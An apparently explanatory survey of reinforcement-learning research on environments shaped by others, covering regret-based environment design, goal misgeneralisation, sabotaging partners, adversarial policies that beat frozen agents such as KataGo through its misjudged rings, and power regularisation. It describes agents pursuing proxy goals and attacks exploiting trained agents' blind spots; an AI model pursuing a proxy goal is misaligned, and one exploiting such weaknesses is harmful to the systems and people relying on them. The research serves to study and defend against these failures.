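Many people who shape a learner's surroundings are pursuing their own interests rather than trying to teach or attack it. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) introduced environments with parameters that someone can adjust. Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues (2021) gave the person who adjusts them, the configurator, a separate reward function, and called the result a non-cooperative configurable MDP. One of their examples is a supermarket owner who places other products near the popular ones so that customers buy more.

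Suppose milk is worth 10 to a customer and each aisle walked subtracts 1. If the milk is one aisle from the door, the customer nets 9 and the owner earns 1. If the owner moves it to the fourth aisle, past the sweets, the customer still does best to fetch it, but nets 6 while the owner earns 3. The customer acts optimally in both layouts. Only the option to leave protects the customer, by limiting how far back the owner can put the milk.

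The owner doesn't know what customers want and has to find the best of a finite set of layouts by watching them. The abstract of *Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* reports that the configurator's regret grows indefinitely if it applies UCB naively, but stays below a fixed limit with the two algorithms that Ramponi and colleagues propose. UCB treats every layout as a separate arm, even though what customers do in one layout, such as crossing the shop for milk, is evidence of what they will do in the others. The guarantee limits only the configurator's regret, so the learner may not benefit. The better the configurator understands the learner, the sooner it finds the layout that best serves its own goals.

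### Environments that shift without anyone intending it

An environment can also react to a policy when nobody is trying to steer the learner. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let the rewards $r_\pi$ and transitions $P_\pi$ depend on the policy π that the learner deploys. Users of a recommendation service, for instance, change their habits as the recommendations change. This gives two different ideas of a good policy:

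$$\pi_{\text{stable}}\in\arg\max_\pi V(\pi;\,P_{\pi_{\text{stable}}},r_{\pi_{\text{stable}}}),\qquad \pi_{\text{optimal}}\in\arg\max_\pi V(\pi;\,P_\pi,r_\pi).$$

A stable policy is the best response to the environment it produces, whereas an optimal policy takes the environment's reaction into account. A learner with a stable policy has no ordinary regret but may have substantial policy regret.

Suppose a service shows sports instead of news a fraction $x$ of the time. Users tire of sports as $x$ grows, so sports earn $1-1.5x$ more clicks than news. The gain over showing only news is $x(1-1.5x)$, which is highest at $x=1/3$, at about 0.17. At $x=2/3$, sports and news earn the same, so the policy is stable, but the gain is zero. Retraining doesn't reach even this stable policy, because a service that shows only sports finds that news would do better, switches to only news, finds that sports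 would do better, and switches back.

Regularisation can stop this cycle. If the service also incurs a penalty of $(x-\tfrac12)^2$, each round of retraining sets $x$ to $1-0.75x$, which shrinks its distance from the fixed point, $x=0.57$, by a quarter. The gain there is 0.08, about half of what is possible. Mandal and colleagues proved more generally that repeatedly optimising a regularised objective leads to a stable policy if the environment doesn't react too strongly. They extended this to learners that take only gradient steps or see a limited number of trajectories.

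*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments that adjust slowly, so their current state also depends on earlier policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that previous methods all aimed for stable policies, which are generally not optimal. It seeks an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy.

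In September 2026, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* questioned how much the learner has to assume about sensitivity, and treated the reactions of rewards and transitions separately. It also notes that when other agents make up the environment, their best responses are often discontinuous, and that opponents may work against a changed policy. The foe in the gridworld moves the reward to the other box as soon as its estimate crosses one half, so no finite bound on sensitivity holds for it.

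## Training in environments chosen by a helper or an adversary

An environment designer may choose among many environments instead of altering one, usually to produce a learner that can handle environments it has never seen. A delivery robot might train in thousands of simulated buildings before it enters a real one. Researchers call each version of the environment a level, and the automatic choice of levels unsupervised environment design. The rule for choosing levels largely determines what the learner becomes good at.

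### Three ways to choose a maze

The simplest designer picks levels at random, which is known as domain randomisation. A purely adversarial designer picks the levels where the learner earns least. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed picking the levels where the learner has the most regret. Regret here compares the learner with the best policy for the same level. If $U_\theta(\pi)$ is what policy π earns in level θ, then

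$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}U_\theta(\pi')-U_\theta(\pi).$$

Suppose a learner gets 1 for reaching the goal of a maze, and the designer has three mazes.

| Maze | Best achievable average | Learner's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unsolvable (goal walled in) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A random designer shows each maze a third of the time. A pure adversary always shows the unsolvable maze, where the learner gets no reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing. A regret maximiser shows the hard maze until the learner solves it more than 90% of the time, then returns to the easy one.

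The rule also affects which policy the learner should prefer. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, a cautious policy earns 0 in each of two levels, while a bold one earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The cautious policy has the better worst result, but the bold policy has the lower maximum regret, 1 rather than 100.

In another example, a safe policy earns 75 in each of five levels. Five risky policies each earn 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth. When levels are chosen at random, the risky policies have a higher average, 80, but each has a regret of 100 in the level where it fails. The safe policy's regret is 25 in every level.

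Dennis and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assumed that every result is either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the two is wider than the spread within either. If some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, then so does any policy with the lowest worst-case regret. This is because the first policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, whereas a policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap.

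This argument holds only if each policy has a fixed result in each level. A learner that picked one of the five risky policies at random before each attempt would earn 80 on average in every level. Its expected regret would be 20, which is lower than the safe policy's, but it would still fail one time in five.

### Adversaries on a leash

Minimising the learner's reward can work if the designer cannot make the task impossible. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced one such method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning. A simulated robot learns to move while a second agent pushes it, and the second agent's reward is the negative of the robot's. The two take turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trains. The pushes stand in for errors the simulator may make in friction, weight and other properties, and a limit on their strength keeps the task possible.

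Dennis and colleagues tested the importance of that limit using a simulated hopping robot. They raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training, then continued training at full strength. The reward-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, and the robot later performed poorly with unfamiliar weights and friction. A regret-maximising adversary kept the task feasible without a carefully tuned limit, and the robot it trained was more robust.

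Some recent systems still use a pure adversary and rule out impossible levels by hand. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5.2 writes both the levels and the policies as Python programs. The level designer generates several variants of the current level and keeps the one where the existing policies get the least reward. Because it could otherwise write unsolvable levels, the researchers restrict it to helper functions that guarantee a solution. They suggest minimax regret as a more principled alternative.

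COvolve also has to deal with forgetting, because a policy written for the newest level may fail in older ones. It keeps all the policies and chooses one at random at the start of each episode. If policy $i$ earns $m_{ij}$ in level $j$, the probabilities $p_i$ solve

$$\max_p\min_j\sum_i p_i\,m_{ij},$$

which gives the mixture its minimax value over the levels written so far. In a simulated town that had played no part in training, the mixture averaged 0.71. The newest policy alone averaged 0.62, and choosing uniformly among all the policies gave 0.13. These averages come from only two training runs. On three standard maze tests the mixture and the newest policy both scored a perfect 1.00, so the mixture made no difference there.

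### PAIRED and its three agents

A designer that maximises regret needs to know the best achievable reward, which is rarely available. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learner. Their method, PAIRED, has a protagonist (the learner that the designer wants to train), an antagonist that plays the same levels, and an adversary that builds them. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
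2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

In an unsolvable maze both learners score 0, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. It gains most from a maze that the antagonist solves quickly and the protagonist doesn't solve at all. A learner that reaches the goal after $M$ of $T$ permitted steps scores $1-0.9M/T$. With 250 steps permitted, the antagonist scores 0.91 in a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.46 in one it solves in 150. If the protagonist fails in both, the adversary gains more from the first. The adversary therefore tends to build the easiest mazes that the protagonist can't yet solve, and these get harder as the protagonist improves.

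The main theorem is that the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret if the three agents are at a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and adversary are jointly playing a best response. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as a single player whose payoff is the negative of the protagonist's. This makes the game zero-sum, so the result follows from the minimax theorem.

The word "jointly" matters because the protagonist's regret can be high even when no agent can do better by changing alone. Suppose the adversary always builds the easy maze, which both learners have mastered, and neither learner can solve the hard one. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve the hard maze because it never comes up, and the adversary gains nothing by building it because the antagonist would fail there too. This is a Nash equilibrium, although the protagonist's regret in the hard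 maze is as high as it can be. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

In the maze experiments, the adversary placed a start, a goal and up to 50 walls on a 13 × 13 grid. The learners could see only a 5 × 5 patch. The researchers then tested the trained protagonists, without further training, in human-designed mazes.

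| Designer's rule | Success in the "Labyrinth" test | Success in the "Maze" test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Minimise reward | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Each percentage covers 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs, so 18% is nine successes. On simpler tests that changed only the number of walls, all the methods did well, except that the reward minimiser did clearly worse with 50 walls.

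PAIRED was sensitive to how the adversary built its mazes. When the adversary filled the grid square by square, the learners only solved mazes with an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 when it placed one object at a time. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained square-by-square adversary builds mostly impossible mazes. Both learners would then always fail, regret would stay at zero, and the adversary would have nothing to learn from.

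These results date from 2020, and many later methods dropped the trained adversary. Prioritised level replay draws levels at random, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the learner on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues write in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that such methods have generally outperformed designers trained by reinforcement learning.

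### Estimating regret without a second learner

Replay methods have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the learner's own results. One common estimate is the learner's best score so far in a level minus the score it currently predicts. If the learner has never reached the goal of the hard maze, its best score there is 0, and the maze looks no more useful than an unsolvable one. Another estimate averages how much better than predicted the learner does at each step, counting any shortfall as zero. Mead and colleagues point out that this is an odd way to look for difficult levels, since a learner usually does worse than predicted in them.

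Their replacement looks for the most promising position that the learner reached and then wasted. Let $V(s)$ be the learner's expected return from state $s$. If the environment has no randomness, the best policy could reach any state that the learner reached, so

$$\mathrm{Regret}\ \ge\ \max_t\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\Big)-V(s_0).$$

Suppose there is no discounting and the only reward comes at the end. If the learner's expected return starts at 0.3, rises to 0.8 as it gets close to the goal, and falls to 0.2 as it goes off course, its regret is at least 0.5.

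The learner only has an estimate of $V$, which can be too high, for instance when the learner sees the goal through a gap too narrow to fit through. An unsolvable maze could then get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level that the learner has never solved. This removes unsolvable mazes, but it also removes solvable ones until the learner happens to solve them.

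They combined this estimate with a designer that builds each maze while the learner explores it. This designer gets a score for each part it builds, whereas one that builds the whole maze in advance gets a single score at the end, which makes it hard to work out which walls mattered. The researchers tested the new designer in mazes with a key and a locked door. Random sampling seldom produces a maze where the door blocks the way, and the problem gets worse as mazes grow. The new designer beat the replay methods on 13 × 13 mazes and by a wider margin on 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 ones, but training took about four times as long.

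### Regret that never falls

Exact regret can also mislead a designer. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two identical doors, with one level for each position. The best policy for each level opens the correct door and earns 1. The learner can't tell which level it is in, so it wins half the time and has a regret of 0.5 however long it trains. The designer will keep choosing the doors over a maze where the learner's regret is 0.4, even if practice in the maze could reduce that regret to zero.

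*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem, which researchers call regret stagnation. One response is to score levels by learnability instead. If the learner solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is zero for levels the learner always or never solves and highest at $p=\tfrac12$. Unsolvable and mastered mazes therefore score zero, but the doors still get the highest possible score because a learner that guesses wins half the time.

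### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

PAIRED's guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and Monette and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to reach it. The original analysis treats policies as rows in a payoff table. In practice the learner and the adversary are both neural networks, so the minimax theorem no longer applies, and this kind of training is often unstable.

Their solution is to give the designer a much simpler job. It has a fixed list of levels and only sets the probability $y_i$ of showing each one. With $x$ for the parameters of the learner's network, the game is

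$$\min_x\max_y\ \sum_i y_i\,\mathrm{Regret}_i(x)+\tau H(y),\qquad H(y)=-\sum_i y_i\log y_i.$$

The entropy term $H$ stops the designer from showing only one level. It also gives the designer a unique best response, with $y_i$ proportional to $e^{\mathrm{Regret}_i/\tau}$. This is the foe's best response in Ortega and Legg's model, with regret in place of lost reward. For the three mazes in the first table, the designer would show the hard one 95% of the time at τ = 0.2 and 51% of the time at τ = 1.

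If the learner changes slowly and the designer quickly, the designer's probabilities stay close to this best response. Monette and colleagues proved that at some point in training the learner then reaches a policy where the slope of its worst-case objective is less than ε. The number of steps needed grows at most like $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving ε can take 16 times as long. Small changes to such a policy would hardly improve it, but a very different policy might still be much better.

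The theorem also assumes a fixed list of levels, a minimum probability for every level and action, and a suitably smooth network. Monette and colleagues tested a version that drops some of these conditions because it performed better without them. For instance, it keeps replacing low-scoring levels with new ones instead of using a fixed list. In simple mazes where they could calculate regret exactly, this version did much better than other methods on the worst cases among the solvable levels. In a more varied set of gridworld tasks, it did better than the other methods only when it used learnability. The proof doesn't cover that case because the designer and the learner are no longer playing a zero-sum game.

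### Learning the wrong goal

A learner can do well in training for the wrong reason. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner earns almost as much reward in training as going to the cheese. If the mouse learns to go to the corner, it will run there skilfully even when the cheese is somewhere else. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner keeps its abilities in new situations but behaves as though it had a different goal, called a proxy goal.

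The paper calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training on such levels never discourages the proxy. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than $C$ below the best possible. Let $q$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $d$ the share after deployment, with $d > q$. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1.

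The first theorem concerns the usual objective, the highest average reward in training. If $q\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best average in training,
- pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, and
- falls more than $dC$ short of the best true reward there.

Such a policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so it loses at most $q$ on average. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 per maze on average. It could lose nearly 1 per maze if the cheese is never in the corner after deployment. The theorem shows that training can end with such a policy, but not how likely this is.

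The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret also earns a true reward within ε of the best possible after deployment, for any mixture of the levels. If the learner can see which level it is in, some policy is best in every level, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mixture of them. If the learner can't see which level it is in, the bound has to allow for the regret that no policy can avoid.

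An error of ε is much harder to achieve under the second objective. A learner whose average regret in training is ε may have an average regret of $\varepsilon/q$ in the distinguishing levels. If $q$ is 1%, it would need an average regret of 0.0001 in training to guarantee 0.01 in those levels. The minimax objective directly requires regret that low in those levels, but the theorem doesn't show how to train a learner that achieves it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the designer can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. If the reward is for reaching the corner, choosing different mazes won't teach the learner the intended goal.

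The researchers ran experiments in three gridworlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves would waste time collecting more than it needed.

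The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Choosing levels at random led to goal misgeneralisation in the corner and key gridworlds until the share reached about 10%. In the dish gridworld, 1% was enough to prevent it. Designers that used regret usually found the distinguishing levels and showed them far more often than random choice did. In the corner gridworld, all of these designers trained mice that went to the cheese when the share was 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

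The best designer was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. It performed well in all three gridworlds at every share above zero. When the designers did not have exact regret, they estimated it as the best score so far minus the current average. In the key gridworld, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random choice.

The estimate can fail. Suppose a mouse always opens exactly one of the three chests in a distinguishing level. Its best and average results are the same, so its estimated regret is 0, although it could have opened two more chests. If the same mouse averages two chests in an ordinary level but has once opened three, its estimated regret there is 1. The designer would then show it more ordinary levels and fewer of the distinguishing levels it needs.

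A designer can only replay levels it has already drawn. When training started with no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. Whoever sets up training therefore has to include the relevant kind of variation in the initial levels or the possible edits, even if they don't know which proxy goal to worry about.

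### Partners who sabotage the team

A learner's partners are part of its environment, so a designer can choose them too. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met, and the whole team receives the same reward. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) trains such an agent with partners that maximise its cooperative regret, which is how much less reward the team receives than it would if the same partner had the best possible teammate.

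Zero regret with every partner may be impossible. Suppose two agents each pick one of two objects and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent that can't tell them apart will have some regret with at least one of them.

Maximising regret also causes a problem that the mazes didn't have. In the game below, each number is the reward that both players receive.

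| Learner | Partner helps | Partner obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| first action | 5 | 1 |
| second action | 5 | 0 |

If the learner takes the second action, its regret is 0 with a helpful partner and 1 with an obstructive one. A designer that maximises regret therefore picks the obstructive partner, which also gives the learner the lowest reward whichever action it takes. Maximising regret ruled out the unsolvable maze because no learner could do better there, but it doesn't rule out the obstructive partner, because the learner can still gain one point. The learner then trains to gain that point with a partner that reduces the team's reward by at least four.

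Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, because the partner acts against its own interest in the game. To prevent it, they allow only rational partners, meaning those whose policy is a best response to at least one possible teammate policy. Obstruction fails this test in the table above, because helping earns the partner more whichever action its teammate takes.

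In a game like the one in their paper, the learner chooses A or B and the partner chooses C, D or E. The team gets 1 for A with C or B with D, 0 for A with D or B with C, and −1 whenever the partner chooses E. An unrestricted adversary always chooses E, so the learner gets −1 whatever it does and learns nothing. A rational adversary never chooses E, because E is not a best response to anything the learner might do. If the learner always chooses A, the rational adversary chooses D, which is the best response to a learner that chooses B. The learner can then improve by choosing B more often. At the equilibrium, it chooses A or B with equal probability and averages 0.5 with any rational partner.

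It is hard to impose this condition on a neural network directly, so Lauffer and colleagues give the partner a private teammate, called a manipulator. The partner $\pi$ learns only to do well with the manipulator $m$, while the manipulator tries to make the partner bad for the learner:

$$\text{partner: }\max_\pi U(\pi,m),\qquad \text{manipulator: }\max_m\,-U(\pi_{\text{learner}},\pi).$$

The manipulator has no direct effect on the learner's reward. As in LOLA, it looks ahead through the partner's next learning steps and changes its play to steer them. In the example, it would play B so that the partner learns D. The researchers discard the manipulators after training. They report that the method avoided self-sabotage and outperformed existing methods in several cooperative games. They used it to build a version of PAIRED.

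The definition of rationality can be too weak to exclude any partner policy. Suppose the learner could also choose an action that gives the team −1 whatever the partner does. Every partner policy, including E, would then be a best response to that action and so count as rational. The training method might still avoid E, since a partner that earns −1 regardless has no incentive to move towards E.

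Wang and colleagues instead require partners to be competent. Their designer adds a bonus for how well the partner does with its best teammate:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi_{\text{learner}},\pi)+\lambda\,V(\pi,\mathrm{BR}(\pi)),$$

where $V$ is the team's expected return and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi)$ is the best teammate for partner π. They proved that any partner that maximises this sum satisfies

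$$V(\pi,\mathrm{BR}(\pi))\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda R_{\max}+R_{\min}}{\lambda+1}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the most that any team can earn and $R_{\min}$ is the least that the learner can earn with any partner. The proof compares the chosen partner with one from the best team. The partner from the best team would score at least $\lambda R_{\max}$ in the designer's sum, because its regret can't be negative. The chosen partner scores $(1+\lambda)V(\pi,\mathrm{BR}(\pi))$ minus the learner's earnings with it, and those earnings are at least $R_{\min}$. If the learner in the table takes the second action, the designer switches to the helpful partner once λ is above 0.25.

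A partner can satisfy this bound and still sabotage the learner. In the cooking game Overcooked, it might work perfectly with a teammate who starts by fetching onions but block the counter if the teammate starts with plates. Its score with the best teammate stays high because that teammate never triggers the blocking. Wang and colleagues therefore apply both the regret and the competence bonus from the starting state and every other state reached in training. They report that the resulting agents did significantly better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with earlier methods, both in Overcooked and in a foraging game.

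The competence requirement suits ad hoc teamwork, whose definition assumes that future partners are competent. A self-driving car or a trading program can't assume this about every agent it meets. If its designer leaves every partner that would sabotage a shared task out of training, it gets no practice with agents that gain when it fails.

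## How hostile opponents and teammates defeat trained agents

Researchers test how a trained learner copes with an agent that gains from its failure by training such an agent against it. They freeze the policy of the learner, called the victim, and reward the new agent whenever the victim fails. The behaviour that the new agent learns is called an adversarial policy.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) models the attack as a two-player Markov game. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, as the can-collecting robot does with a colleague whose habits never change. The attacker only needs to see the victim's actions, not its internal workings. A fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

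In a zero-sum game, the victim's exploitability is the most that an opponent who knows its strategy can earn above the minimax value. The amount a trained attacker earns above that value is a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack therefore shows that the victim has a weakness, but a better attacker might still succeed where one has failed.

### Winning without playing well

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to beat simulated robots that had learned to compete by playing old versions of their opponents for 680 million steps or more. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

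The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by feeding the runner a fixed, typical starting position instead of the blocker's real one.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Can't see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The blindfolded runner did worse against a normal blocker but hardly ever lost to the adversarial one. The attack therefore works through what the runner observes. An ideal reasoner could never do worse by seeing more, since it could ignore the extra information, but the runner's network did not ignore it.

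Seeing an unfamiliar opponent isn't enough to make the runner fail. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. The runner's network activity was also slightly further from normal against the adversarial blocker than against the random one.

The attack was weaker in games that gave the attacker less freedom. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, a player that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It beat one victim 88% of the time but two others only 62% and 45% of the time, which was worse than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse still when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim observing only 15 joint positions that the attacker controls, instead of 24. A four-legged robot may also be harder to topple, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

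The obvious defence is to let the runner practise against the attacker. This cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Practising against both kinds of opponent mostly fixed that, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original attacker had, but they had to trip the runner up instead of confusing it from a distance. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) later produced stronger adversarial policies and reported that practising against them made victims substantially more resilient to attacks from several algorithms.

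### Beating superhuman Go programs

The robots played worse than humans would, which may be why they lost. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Training the network took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor (GPU). Search is measured in visits per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human.

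The attacker also searched ahead, querying KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Self-play programs instead predict an opponent's replies with their own network. The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The attacker first succeeded against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers added a rule that forbade such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

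They then trained another attacker against the patched program, and it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched version, it won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where a move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, which took about 14% as much compute to train as KataGo.

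The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared a ring with a position that differed by a single stone and found that a few channels in one layer of the network responded very differently. Retraining KataGo on such positions changed the same channels. This suggests that the attacker exploits a specific error in how KataGo judges rings, rather than having found a lucky sequence of moves.

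Human players could use the error too. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

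### New attacks on retrained programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the retrained network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits.

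In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after KataGo had practised for longer, and they also tested two new ones. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to beat it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how well attackers did when trained against each finished program.

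| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every attack except the one in the top row used rings again. The rings had different shapes and sizes, but to a human they were minor variations, no harder to defend against than the original. The result for the transformer rules out one popular explanation, that convolutional networks judge a group of stones too locally. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself is never penalized for a mistake those copies can't exploit, so training doesn't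 push it to correct the mistake.

The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, but it had used less than 5% of the compute that went into the victim. During the nine rounds, finding each attack took 18 times as much compute as learning to beat it. (The two figures are compatible if the victim's total includes KataGo's original training.) Blocking a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, but a defender who wants to block the next one has to find it before the attacker does.

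The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't describe KataGo today. Tseng and colleagues hoped that training with a varied population of opponents might work better than plain self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports discouraging results from a two-player game in which new opponents trained against frozen agents. These opponents beat agents from league training, which uses such a population, about 94% of the time. They beat agents trained without a league 90% to 96% of the time, so any benefit from the league was too small to see in three runs.

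Some recent methods look for weaknesses without training a conventional opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches for situations in which a trained agent fails. This is faster than training an opponent because the searcher doesn't have to learn to play. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of a self-play agent's available moves in small poker games and other domains. Targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531 states. The agents didn't recover with further training.

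### One teammate can ruin everyone's result

A Go program is trained to face an opponent that tries to beat it, whereas agents trained as a team for a shared reward learn to rely on each other. The most efficient arrangement is often an assembly line, in which each agent does one step and depends on all the others. The expected team reward is high as long as every agent does its part, as they all do in training. If one agent breaks down, is hijacked or acquires different incentives, production stops.

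Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to each agent's objective that penalises this dependence. They define the power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ as the most that $j$ could take from $i$ by acting against it for a single step. (This differs from the POWER measure described earlier, which concerns what an agent could achieve for itself.) If $V_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s expected return when everybody follows the joint policy π, and $V_i(s,a_j)$ is its return when $j$ takes action $a_j$ once and then goes back to normal, then

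$$\mathrm{power}(i,j\mid s,\pi)=V_i(s)-\min_{a_j}V_i(s,a_j).$$

With two agents, agent $i$ then maximises

$$V_i(s)-\lambda\sum_{t}\mathrm{power}(i,j\mid s_t,\pi),$$

where λ sets how much reward it will give up to be less dependent.

A one-step game shows the trade-off. The trusting action earns a player 3 if its partner cooperates, but a hostile partner can reduce that to 0. The guarded action earns 2 whatever the partner does. Under the new objective, the trusting action is worth $3-3\lambda$, so the player prefers the guarded action if $\lambda$ is above one third.

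The penalty has to apply in every state, including those the team reaches only after an agent has misbehaved. If it applied only at the start, the remaining agents would go back to the assembly line after the first failure and rely on their partners more than before, because the calculation allows for only one hostile step and that step would already have happened.

Li and Dennis proved that, for any λ, the agents have a set of policies from which none of them wants to depart. Nash's theorem doesn't give this directly, since the payoffs now depend on the policies themselves. The proof instead uses a modified game in which, with probability $p$, an adversary takes over a partner for one step chosen at random from the $T$ steps of the episode. Without discounting, this lowers agent $i$'s expected return by

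$$\frac{p}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{power}(i,j\mid s_t,\pi),$$

which has the same form as the penalty. (Li and Dennis set $p=\lambda$, which is exact if the penalty averages power over the episode instead of adding it up.) An agent that penalises power is thus preparing for a partner that might turn on it once.

Two training methods use this idea. Sample-based regularisation occasionally replaces a partner's action with a hostile one during training. PRIM calculates the power at every step and subtracts it from the reward, which requires a simulator that can go back and try a different action.

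The main tests used a version of the cooking game Overcooked with two cooks, one who can reach only tomatoes and one who can reach only onions. Each has its own distant pot, and they share a closer one. The team makes the most soup, nine bowls, if one cook uses the shared pot and the other uses its own, but the other cook can then spoil a soup by dropping the wrong ingredient into the shared pot. If both use their own pots, they make eight bowls. In a more dangerous version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points.

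| Task | Training | Team reward | Power over each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Team reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Soup | Sample-based | 94.2 | 118 and 71 |
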